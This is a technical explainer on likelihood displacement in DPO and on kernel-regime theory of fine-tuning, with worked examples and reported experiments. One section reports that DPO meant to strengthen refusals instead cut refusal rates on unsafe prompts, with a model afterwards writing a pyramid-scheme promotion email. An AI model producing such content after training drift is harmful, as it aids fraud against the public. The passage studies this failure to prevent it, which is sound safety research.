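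Their second theorem shows which tokens gain probability. For any token $v$ outside the pair, the log-probability changes at a rate of $\beta(1-a)$ times $\langle W_v,W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle+c$, where $c$ is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are therefore those whose rows $W_v$ have the largest inner product with $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. In the last-layer model, all these tokens change at the same rate, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will benefit.

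The directions of the rows often encode meaning, which may explain catastrophic displacement. Subtracting the row for "Never" from the row for "No" removes much of what the two words have in common, and what remains may point towards something unrelated or opposite. Razin and colleagues split differences like this one into a part along the preferred token's row and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases they measured. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along the row.

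### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the embeddings have two dimensions. Let the rows of $W$ be $(4,0)$ for the preferred token, $(4,4)$ for the dispreferred token and $(0,-8)$ for the remaining one, and let $h=(1.56,-0.52)$. The logits are 6.24, 4.16 and 4.16, which gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

The average row is $\bar W=(3.6,-0.4)$, so $W_{y^+}-\bar W=(0.4,0.4)$. The difference $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ is $(0,-4)$, and the inner product of these two vectors is $-1.6$. The squared length of $h$ is about 2.70, and multiplying it by $1-0.8+0.1$ gives 0.81. The table's entries for the other tokens come from the same calculation, and all entries leave out the common factor $\beta(1-a)$.

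| Rate of change of log-probability | Only $W$ trained | Only $h$ trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred token | +0.81 | −1.60 | −0.79 |
| Dispreferred token | −4.60 | −17.60 | −22.20 |
| Remaining token | −1.89 | +30.40 | +28.51 |

Whether the preferred answer's probability rises or falls therefore depends on the choice of simplified model. In all three versions, the gap between the preferred and the dispreferred token widens, so the loss falls. When $h$ moves along $(0,-4)$, the preferred logit does not change, because the preferred row is at right angles to that direction. The preferred token loses probability only because the logit of the remaining token, which does not appear in the training data, rises so quickly.

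Razin and colleagues derive rates at a single moment and list this as a limitation of their theory. In the one-pair, one-token case the whole path has an exact solution. Let $D=W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ and measure time by the accumulated value $\tau$ of $\beta(1-a)$. The equations are then linear:

$$\frac{dh}{d\tau}=D,\qquad \frac{dD}{d\tau}=2h$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss starts at 0.69. When it reaches 0.59, the preferred token's probability has dropped from 0.8 to 0.31 and the remaining token's probability has risen to 0.69. At a loss of 0.48, the preferred token's probability is 0.03. It eventually recovers because the token's row keeps growing, but it passes one half again only after the loss has fallen below one millionth, and any practical training run would have stopped before then.

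The result also depends on the relative sizes of $W$ and $h$, which the probabilities do not determine. Halving every row of $W$ and doubling $h$ leaves all the logits unchanged, but the contribution from $W$ becomes +3.24 and that from $h$ becomes −0.40, so the preferred token now rises. The unconstrained-features model therefore has to assume how easily training moves an embedding compared with a row of $W$, which in a transformer is determined by the weights below the output layer.

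### Longer responses and the CHES score

With longer responses, the roles of $W$ and $h$ are partly reversed. The third theorem of Razin and colleagues assumes, for simplicity, that the two responses differ from their first token on. Write $h^{\pm}_k$ for the embedding that the model has just before the $k$-th token of $y^{\pm}$. Training the shared $W$ contributes

$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^{+}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^+_{k'}\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^{-}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k,h^-_{k'}\rangle$$

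to the rate at which the preferred response gains log-probability, again up to the factor $\beta(1-a)$. Each coefficient compares the model's prediction errors at two positions:

$$\alpha^{\pm}_{k,k'}=\big\langle e_{y^+_k}-\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^+_{<k}),\;\; e_{y^{\pm}_{k'}}-\pi(\cdot\mid x,y^{\pm}_{<k'})\big\rangle$$

and lies between −2 and 2.

Training the embeddings contributes the same first-token term as before, plus a squared length, which is never negative, for every later token of the preferred response. The only context the two responses share is the bare prompt, and every context has its own free embedding, so lowering the dispreferred response's probability cannot change the later embeddings of the preferred one. After the first token, moving the embeddings can therefore only help the preferred response, and any harm comes through the shared $W$.

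Razin and colleagues turn the third theorem into a score by setting every $\alpha$ to one. The double sums collapse, and reversing the sign, so that a high score predicts a fall, gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_k h^+_k,\;\sum_{k'}h^-_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

It has the same form as the general condition for the preferred answer's probability to fall, but with summed embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one forward pass over the data and no training.

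Setting the coefficients to one is a rough approximation. Across three models and two datasets, on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive, so the score gives the wrong sign to a sizeable minority. The score also ignores the size of the coefficients. If the model gives a token probability 0.99 and a single alternative the remaining 0.01, then $\alpha^+_{k,k}=0.0002$. If it gives each of them 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5, but CHES weights the token equally in both cases. Razin and colleagues defend the simplification by pointing to its results, which is reasonable for a tool that ranks training pairs but weaker as support for the theorem behind it.

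The score is also sensitive to length. If all the embeddings were the same unit vector, CHES would equal $n_+(n_--n_+)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and dispreferred responses, which is positive exactly when the dispreferred response is longer. Real embeddings differ, but for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, over 99% of the inner products on UltraFeedback were positive. One of that model's highest-scoring pairs has a 210-token preferred answer and a 425-token dispreferred one. In one of its lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer is a 508-token recipe and the dispreferred one is a 16-token fragment.

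Every term in CHES comes from training $W$, so the last-layer model includes them all. If the score predicts displacement well, that supports the account based on the shared output layer, but it is not evidence that embeddings have to move. The argument that they do depends on the one-token experiments.

### One prompt, one token

For these experiments, Razin and colleagues used prompts from the Persona dataset, as Im and Li did. They ran one epoch of SFT on assigned one-word answers, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They did ten runs for each model and pair of answers and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over runs.

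| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
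| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because nearly all the probability moved from "Yes" to other forms of the same word. The tokenizer treats "yes" and "yes" with a leading space as separate tokens, and these had gained 0.26 and 0.69 by the end. Cases where the two answers mean nearly the same thing are more worrying. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. This shift towards "Yes" was brief, and by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90.

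These figures measure the drop from the highest point to a later low point, not the change from the start of training to the end. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was still well above its starting probability after 100 steps. "Sure" in Llama-3-8B, for example, had gained 0.86. These four runs do not meet the definition of displacement, which compares the model before and after training. They still contradict the last-layer model, in which the preferred token's probability cannot fall at any step.

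It is less clear whether the unconstrained-features model predicts the right size for the effect. In Llama-3-8B, the measured lengths put the rows for "Yes" and "No" about 0.86 apart. To hold "Yes" at 0.99 and "No" at 0.01 or less, the embedding needs a squared length of at least 28. With an embedding that long, the positive contribution from $W$ outweighs any effect of moving $h$, unless some likely token has a row more than 30 units away from the row for "Yes". So if embeddings moved at the speed the unconstrained-features model assigns to them, "Yes" should probably have kept rising. The explanation can still hold if a transformer moves its embeddings much faster than that. This is plausible because billions of weights feed into them, but the theory leaves out the architecture, so it cannot be used to calculate how much faster they move. The same bound does not rule out the falls in OLMo-1B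 and Gemma-2B.

### Ranking whole datasets

Razin and colleagues also tested CHES in a more practical setting, using UltraFeedback. They scored 5,000 preference pairs, took subsets of 512 pairs around the lowest score, the three quartiles and the highest score, and trained each model on each subset separately. In every model, preferred responses lost more log-probability when the subset's scores were higher. In the lowest-scoring subset, their log-probability rose. The pattern also held on the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO, a preference loss that replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared error.

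Two other measures of similarity failed to identify the harmful pairs: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' last embeddings. In subsets chosen by either measure, the preferred responses nearly always gained probability. Neither measure simply compares lengths, so length may still account for part of the success of CHES. Training was also short, at 16 steps (one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32), which suits a theory of instantaneous rates.

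### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The experiment most relevant to safety used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or compliance, and refusals counted as better. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

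One epoch of DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The data did not reward helpfulness, and whenever a pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, the refusal was preferred. In one example, Llama twice declined to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme before training, but wrote it afterwards. Refusals also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with two refusals, or only on those with two compliant answers.

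They then compared three remedies. The first was to add a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$, to the loss. This adds $\lambda\|g_+\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response gains, so it pushes that response up in any model. Another was to use human-labelled answers collected from a range of models, always with a refusal against a compliant answer. The last was to keep only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing by response length so that the filter did not simply select for it. The average changes in the log-probability of the preferred responses were:

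| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Both the supervised term and the filter prevented the loss of refusals, and the filter raised the refusal rate more. But the preferred responses lost a great deal of probability under the filter, so displacement and the loss of refusals are evidently separate. A model can become less likely to produce one exact refusal but more likely to refuse overall, if the probability moves to refusals that are worded differently. CHES estimates how much probability the preferred response loses, whereas safety depends on which responses gain it. Razin and colleagues also derive a formula for where the probability goes, but its coefficients have no typical sign, and the researchers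 leave the question open.

One weakness of the comparison is that the filtered run also involved far less training, since five percent of the training set is about 18 pairs, less than a single batch. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but it does not easily explain why they rose. Training on a random subset of the same size would have helped to separate the effect of filtering from the effect of less training. Razin and colleagues also used a fairly high learning rate in the refusal experiments, the largest that kept training stable. For the original data, it was 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. They do not claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that many developers have used it successfully.

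### A prompt that training never touched

The three-token example shows how the unconstrained-features model can fail on a new prompt. Suppose a paraphrase of the training prompt starts with the same embedding, $(1.56,-0.52)$, but does not appear in the training data. Training affects its predictions only through the changes in $W$. The preferred token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.03 on the training prompt but rises from 0.8 to 0.90 on the paraphrase. In a real transformer, the two probabilities should change in nearly the same way.

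Measurements on held-out data match the transformer rather than this prediction. Razin and colleagues found similar drops in refusals on their test prompts. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and found that the average log-probability of preferred responses also fell on the test set.

These results do not prove that movement of the embeddings caused the drop on new prompts, because for responses longer than one token, changes to the shared $W$ can lower the probability of preferred answers to unseen prompts even if the embeddings stay fixed. This could have happened in the refusal experiment, since refusals use similar words whatever the request, and the embeddings of their contexts probably have positive inner products. Repeating that experiment with only $W$ trained would show how much of the drop depends on changes in the embeddings.

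This limitation also applies to answers to training prompts. Refusal rates depend on text the language model writes itself, which after the first few tokens usually differs from both training responses and so forms contexts that the training data did not contain. In the unconstrained-features model, training can move the embedding of a training prompt and change how an answer to it begins, but the rest of a newly written answer depends on embeddings that stay fixed.

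### Changing the loss

Later remedies mostly change the DPO objective rather than the data. DPO-Shift, proposed by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the log-ratio of the dispreferred response by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. For a single pair, the preferred response then gains probability in proportion to $\|g_+\|^2-f\,\langle g_+,g_-\rangle$, so when the inner product is positive, a smaller $f$ weakens the harmful second term.

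They checked this condition with the gradients of an actual network, a Llama-3-8B model after SFT, and found a positive inner product for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. This is more direct evidence than CHES, because it assumes nothing about how embeddings move. But for the preferred response to lose probability, the inner product must also exceed $\|g_+\|^2$. The drawback of reducing $f$ is that it also slows the fall of the dispreferred response, and for 81.7% of the pairs the calculation predicted a smaller gap between the two responses than DPO would give. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ fairly close to 1. In their tests with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, DPO-Shift could outperform DPO.

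*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) explains displacement through the penalty in the RLHF objective, without using embeddings. That penalty is meant to keep the model near the reference model on every possible response, but the DPO loss involves only the responses in the dataset. The paper proves that the same loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty applies to those responses alone, so moving probability to any other response is not penalised. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best solution to this problem leaves every response in the dataset, including the preferred ones, with at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its original probability.

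The factor $1/e$ comes from the KL divergence, which applies the function $t\log t$ to the ratio $t=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This function has its minimum at $t=1/e$. Pipano and colleagues propose functions with a minimum at 1 or above. Their example, $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, leads to a loss called SquaredPO, which works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, equal to the original $\beta$ divided by $t$. If a preferred response loses half its probability, its $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model.

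This challenges the idea that embedding geometry is the root cause, but both accounts can be right. The argument about the loss concerns optimal solutions and does not predict which pairs will show displacement or how quickly. The DPO loss allows the preferred answer to lose probability, but whether it does depends on what training can change in the model. In the last-layer model, a single pair of one-token answers trained with the same loss never shows displacement.

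Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO mainly by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses still lost probability, but less than under DPO. After one epoch the two methods performed about equally well, with win rates against the starting model of 50.8% for SquaredPO and 51.8% for DPO. After four epochs, SquaredPO's win rate was 51.0% and DPO's was 34.7%. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary for resisting displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

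In their runs, the initial direction of change in a preferred response's probability was a good guide to its later path under DPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% went on losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. In the one-token runs, however, several preferred tokens gained probability in the first few steps and lost it later, so instantaneous rates do not always predict a whole training run.

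## The linearised network and the conditions for the kernel regime

The linearised model includes the network, which the unconstrained-features model leaves out, but assumes that every output changes linearly with the weights.

### A straight line in the weights

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be one output of the network, for example the logit of a particular token after context $x$, and let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights. The linearised model is

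$$\bar f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The formula is linear in $\theta$ but not in the text $x$, because both $f(x;\theta_0)$ and the gradient come from running the full transformer. The gradient plays the part that the hidden embedding plays in the last-layer model: it is a fixed description of the input. But it has one entry for every weight in the network, not a few thousand.

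The model's kernel is the eNTK at the starting weights, which for a single output is

$$K_0(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\rangle$$

A network is in the kernel regime only if its empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) stays nearly constant during training. The existence of an eNTK is not evidence for the regime, because any network has one at any weights.

### From gradient descent to kernel regression

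Take the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_u(\bar f(x_u)-y_u)^2$. Gradient flow on the linearised model moves the weights by

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_u\big(\bar f(x_u)-y_u\big)\,\nabla f(x_u;\theta_0)$$

Now collect the outputs on the training inputs in a vector $\bar f$, the targets in $y$, and the kernel values between training inputs in a matrix $K_0$. Taking the inner product of the equation with each training gradient gives

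$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=-K_0(\bar f-y),\qquad \bar f(t)-y=e^{-K_0t}\,(f_0-y)$$

where $f_0$ holds the pretrained outputs. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $K_0$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks as $e^{-\mu t}$, so the eigenvalues determine what the model learns first.

Suppose two training prompts have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other. The kernel matrix has eigenvalue 3 for the part of the error that the prompts share and 1 for the part in which they differ. If the first output starts 1 too low and the second starts correct, then at $t=1$ the first is still 0.21 too low and the second is 0.16 too high. Both errors shrink to zero as training continues.

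For a new input $x$, write $k(x)$ for its kernel values with the training inputs. The weights only ever move along the training gradients, so if $K_0$ is invertible, the prediction after long training is

$$\bar f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{\top}K_0^{-1}(y-f_0)$$

This is kernel regression on the pretrained model's errors. In the example, the output on a third prompt, whose kernel values with the two training prompts are 1 and 0, rises by 0.67 even though that prompt wasn't in the training data.

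Adding a penalty on the size of the change replaces $K_0^{-1}$ with $(K_0+\sigma I)^{-1}$, and the model no longer fits the data exactly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* uses this form to bound the training error in terms of the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $K_0$, $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$. The remaining error is between $\sigma/(\sigma+\mu_{\max})$ and $\sigma/(\sigma+\mu_{\min})$ times the starting error. In the two-prompt example with $\sigma=1$, that is between a quarter and a half. The paper's version starts from outputs of zero, so the starting error in its bound is the length of $y$. For a pretrained model, the bound should use $y-f_0$ instead, which may be much smaller.

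### Two conditions

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define kernel behaviour by two properties. Linearisation requires each training step to change the output by about as much as its gradient predicts:

$$f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\approx\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1}),\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\rangle$$

"Features" here means gradients, not hidden embeddings, so fixed features require the gradient to stay close to its initial value, $\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\approx\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$. The derivative of a logit with respect to its row of $W$ is the hidden embedding $h_x$, so fixed gradients imply that $h_x$ barely changes relative to its length. When multiplied by $W$, even this small change can shift the logits as much as training $W$ does. The linearised model includes this shift, but the last-layer model leaves it out.

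Neither property implies the other. Linearisation can hold at every step while the gradient changes a lot over many steps, as the next example shows. The gradient can also be the same before and after a step for which linearisation fails. For example, a single weight with $f(\theta)=\theta+\sin\theta$ has gradient $1+\cos\theta$, which is 2 at both $\theta=0$ and $\theta=2\pi$. A step from 0 to $2\pi$ leaves the gradient unchanged, but the output rises by $2\pi$ while the linear prediction is $4\pi$. This needs a very large step, because the prediction is exact if the gradient stays fixed throughout the step. At the small learning rates typical of fine-tuning, linearisation of single steps almost always holds, so the remaining question is whether the gradients stay fixed.

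### A network with two weights

The smallest model that can leave the kernel regime is $f=ab$. Its gradient is $(b,a)$ and its kernel is $a^2+b^2$. Start from $a=b=1$, so that the output is 1 and the kernel is 2, and train towards a target $y$ with the squared loss. The two weights stay equal, so the kernel is always $2f$, and the true and linearised models follow

$$\frac{df}{dt}=2f\,(y-f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=2\,(y-\bar f)$$

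We can see what happens to an input outside the training data by adding another output $g=a$ that shares a weight with $f$ but has no target.

| | Target 1.1 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel at the end of training | 2.2 | 8 |
| Time to cut the error to a thirtieth, true model | 1.59 | 0.60 |
| The same, linearised model | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Final value of $g$, true model | 1.049 | 2 |
| Final value of $g$, linearised model | 1.05 | 2.5 |

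The frozen kernel describes training well when the target is near. When the target is far, the same error changes the full network's output four times as fast at the end of training as at the start, and the linearised model takes almost three times as long as the full network to reach the target. Both models still reach it, so comparing their final training accuracy would not detect the failure.

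The linearised model gets the untrained output $g$ wrong, as well as the speed of training. The kernel value between $g$ and $f$ grows only from 1 to 2, while the kernel of $f$ with itself grows from 2 to 8. The change in $g$ per unit change in $f$ therefore halves, so no rescaling of time can correct the linearised prediction of 2.5.

Researchers use "the linearised model" to mean two things, which give different outputs in this example. The first is the linear formula trained from scratch, which reaches $a=b=2.5$ and an output of 4. The second is the linear formula evaluated at the trained network's final weights, $a=b=2$, which gives an output of 3. Malladi and colleagues measure the second in their experiments. In this example it recovers two thirds of the improvement even though the kernel has quadrupled, so a partial recovery of this kind is weak evidence that the kernel stayed constant.

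### Wide networks with random weights

The oldest argument for the kernel regime concerns width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) showed that the kernel of an infinitely wide network does not change during gradient descent, if the starting weights are random draws from suitably scaled Gaussian distributions. A wider version of the product shows why:

$$f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_ib_i,\qquad K=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(a_i^2+b_i^2)$$

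With $n$ pairs of weights to share the work, each weight has to move by only about $1/\sqrt n$. Under gradient flow on one example, the kernel obeys an exact rule:

$$K^2=K_0^2+\frac{4\,(f^2-f_0^2)}{n}$$

Suppose the output starts at 1 and the kernel at 2. When the output reaches 4, the kernel is 8 for $n=1$, about 2.14 for $n=100$ and about 2.002 for $n=10{,}000$.

The premises are large width, random starting weights and a particular scaling. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it violates the second by definition. The scaling matters just as much. Replacing $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$ and raising the learning rate by a factor of $n$ to compensate removes the division by $n$ from the rule. With this scaling, if every $a_i$ and $b_i$ starts at 1, the kernel goes from 2 to 8 at any width. Malladi and colleagues cite Yang and Hu (2021) for the general result that the starting variance,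 multiplier and learning rate of each weight matrix determine whether a very wide network learns features.

There is also good reason to think that pretraining does not happen in the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues quote another theorem of Yang and Hu, about infinitely wide networks pretrained in that regime. If a developer replaces the last layer of such a network with a freshly initialised one, fine-tuning it is the same as training from scratch. Pretraining would then not help with any task that needs a new last layer, but developers find that it does. So if fine-tuning happens in the kernel regime, width alone cannot explain why, and the explanation has to involve something that happens after pretraining.

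### Multiplying the output

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that essentially any model with trainable parameters, including narrow networks and models that are not networks, becomes lazy if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. In a two-layer network with random normal weights, a large initial variance has this effect.

To see the mechanism in the product model, let the output be $\alpha(ab-1)$, which is zero at $a=b=1$, and let the target be 3. With $\alpha=1$, $ab$ must reach 4 and the kernel quadruples. With $\alpha=30$, $ab$ only needs to reach 1.1 and the kernel grows by a tenth. Starting from zero output is essential. If the output were $30ab$, it would start at 30, so $ab$ would have to fall to 0.1 and the kernel would shrink by 90%.

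Supervised fine-tuning meets neither premise, because pretrained logits are not near zero and developers do not multiply them by large constants. DPO comes closer, because the difference of log-ratios in its loss is zero when training starts from the reference model, and $\beta$ multiplies that difference as $\alpha$ does here. The difference has to reach 2.2 at $\beta=1$, and 22 at $\beta=0.1$, to bring the sigmoid in the loss to 0.9. A small $\beta$ should therefore push DPO away from the kernel regime if training continues until the pairs are well separated, though early stopping could prevent this.

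### A task the model can already nearly do

Malladi and colleagues give an argument for pretrained models. They consider masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text, and treat classification as filling in a blank. To classify a film review, one appends "It was" and a blank, then compares the logits of "great" and "terrible". This adds no new weights, and a good model should fill the blank fairly well before any fine-tuning.

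Let $\chi$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, written $g_u$ in section 1. A task is natural if $\chi$ tends to zero for each of its examples as the width of the pretrained model tends to infinity. For the usual cross-entropy loss, this means that an infinitely wide pretrained model already gives each correct answer probability one. The theorem states that fine-tuning on a natural task has both properties of kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit.

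One gradient step on $f=ab$ contains the main idea. The step changes the output by

$$-\eta\chi\,(a^2+b^2)+\eta^2\chi^2\,ab$$

The first term is the linear prediction and the second is its error. From $a=b=1$ with $\eta=0.1$, a target of 4 gives $\chi=-3$, a linear term of 0.6 and an error of 0.09. A target of 1.1 gives $\chi=-0.1$, a linear term of 0.02 and an error of 0.0001. The linear term is proportional to $\chi$ and the error to $\chi^2$, so the error falls from 15% of the linear term to 0.5%. Malladi and colleagues do the same calculation for a three-layer linear network. In pretraining, $\chi$ does not vanish as width grows, so the higher-order term remains and the network learns features. In fine-tuning on a natural task, the higher-order term vanishes.

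The full proof treats a small $\chi$ as a reduction in the learning rate, which is enough to move a wide network out of feature learning. It covers pretrained starting weights and most architectures, including transformers. Its demanding assumption is naturalness. It also makes the fairly mild assumptions that outputs and hidden vectors stay bounded as width grows, that training can still change the output, and that the loss has a bounded second derivative.

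Under that premise, the outputs change only by an amount of order $\chi$. The theorem therefore describes small corrections to a model that is already nearly right. It does not cover fine-tuning with a randomly initialised classifier, because $\chi$ then starts large at any width. There is little direct evidence for the premise. In a comparison of two sizes of RoBERTa, a small masked language model, the average $\chi$ was lower in the wider model on only four of nine tasks.

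Many fine-tunes of interest are not natural in this sense. When a developer trains a model to answer requests it currently refuses, $\chi$ starts close to its maximum. DPO from the reference model is not natural either, because its pull starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, however well the model already ranks the two answers. The kernel regime may still hold in these cases, but this theorem gives no reason to expect it.

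### Adam and the sign of the gradient

Everything so far assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. Early in training with a small learning rate, the gradients in both averages are computed at nearly the same weights, so the ratio is close to $+1$ or $-1$. Each weight moves by about $\eta$, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

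If the network also shows kernel behaviour, Malladi and colleagues prove that a step on input $x_t$ changes the output for $x$ by about $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\chi_t)\,K_{\text{sign}}(x,x_t)$, where

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x';\theta_0))\big\rangle$$

This kernel is not symmetric, and it can differ in sign from the ordinary one. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients for prompts A and B are $(3,\,0.1)$ and $(-0.1,\,2)$. The ordinary kernel between them is −0.1, so under gradient descent they hardly affect each other. Under the sign-based kernel, raising A's output raises B's (coefficient 1.9), but raising B's lowers A's (coefficient −2.9). Using the ordinary eNTK to predict the effects of training with Adam may therefore give the wrong direction of influence between two prompts.

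The derivation works for one example at a time and a single output. In a larger batch, Adam takes the sign of the summed gradient, which generally differs from the sum of the individual gradients' signs. The natural-task theorem also needs an extra assumption for Adam. Under gradient descent, a small $\chi$ makes the steps small, but taking the sign discards the size of $\chi$. Malladi and colleagues therefore assume that developers lower the fine-tuning learning rate in proportion to $\chi$. They note that the best learning rates are lower for fine-tuning than for pretraining, which supports lowering the rate but not the exact proportion.

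The approximation breaks down later in training. Adam's running averages then contain gradients computed at earlier weights, so two runs with the same current weights and the same next example can take different steps if their histories differ. A kernel that depends only on two inputs and the starting weights cannot represent that history. Malladi and colleagues report a result by Littwin and Yang (2023) that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

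### Forcing the weights to stay close

The penalty that *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* proposes acts on the distance from the starting weights. With the squared loss $\mathcal R$, the objective becomes:

$$\mathcal R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

In practice, the paper applies the penalty pulling $\theta$ towards $\theta_0$ only when $\langle\nabla\mathcal R(\theta),\theta-\theta_0\rangle\ge0$, which means that moving back would not raise the loss on the task. The training error therefore never increases under gradient flow.

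The bounds use three numbers. $E$ is the starting error on the training data, $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move, and $L'$ limits how fast the gradients can change. If the penalty is always active, the weights satisfy

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2LE\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, the right-hand side becomes $2LEt$ and grows throughout training, but a penalty keeps it from exceeding $2LE/\lambda$. Since $L$ and $L'$ only need to hold within some distance $r$ of the starting weights, a penalty of at least $2LE/r$ keeps the whole run inside the region where the theory applies. A weaker penalty guarantees this only for a limited time. A model that starts close to its targets needs a weaker penalty, which agrees with the idea behind natural tasks.

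The next theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the penalised network and those of the linearised model:

$$\|f_{\theta_t}(X)-\bar f_{\bar\theta_t}(X)\|\le 2L^2E\Big(\frac{4L'E}{\lambda}+1\Big)\Big(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the training data and $\bar\theta_t$ are the weights of the linearised model, which is trained without the penalty in the proof. The term with $L'$ measures curvature. The $+1$ comes from the penalty and remains even if the network is linear.

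A single weight with $f=\theta$ shows the effect. It starts at 0, with a target of 1 and a penalty of $\lambda=2$. The penalty makes the model settle at 0.5, while the unpenalised linear model goes to 1. The true gap is therefore 0.5 even though there is no curvature, and raising $\lambda$ widens it. By $t=10$ the bound has reached 19. The theorem does show that a penalty can limit the error from curvature in a long run. With a fixed penalty, the bound eventually grows only in proportion to time, whereas as $\lambda$ goes to zero it becomes $4L^2L'E^2t^2$, which grows with the square of time. But the bound still grows without limit, so it cannot establish that the two models agree at the end of training.

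The theorem also covers only the training inputs, so it does not bound the gap on new prompts, where the error in the product example was clearest. It assumes squared loss and gradient descent, while the paper's experiments use cross-entropy and AdamW. The paper justifies the change of loss by noting that the KL divergence behaves much like a squared error when two distributions are close. The paper also says that the linearity analysis does not apply to fine-tuning without the penalty.

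### Policy gradients with moving features

Theories of wide networks need not freeze the features. Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, study reinforcement learning in the mean-field regime, where a network's output is an average over its $N$ hidden units:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp f(s,a),\qquad f(s,a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi(s,a;w_i)$$

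Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $w_i$ are the weights of unit $i$. This is the $1/n$ scaling from the product example, and Agazzi and Lu rescale time by $N$ to match. Each unit's weights change substantially no matter how many units there are, so the features still change in the limit. The theory uses a differential equation to describe how the distribution of units over possible weights evolves.

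The reward includes a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the KL divergence from a uniform policy. Agazzi and Lu prove that the training dynamics can come to rest only at an optimal policy. The argument is short when there is just one situation. Write each unit as an output weight times a feature $\phi(a;\bar w)$. If training has stopped, the force on every output weight is zero:

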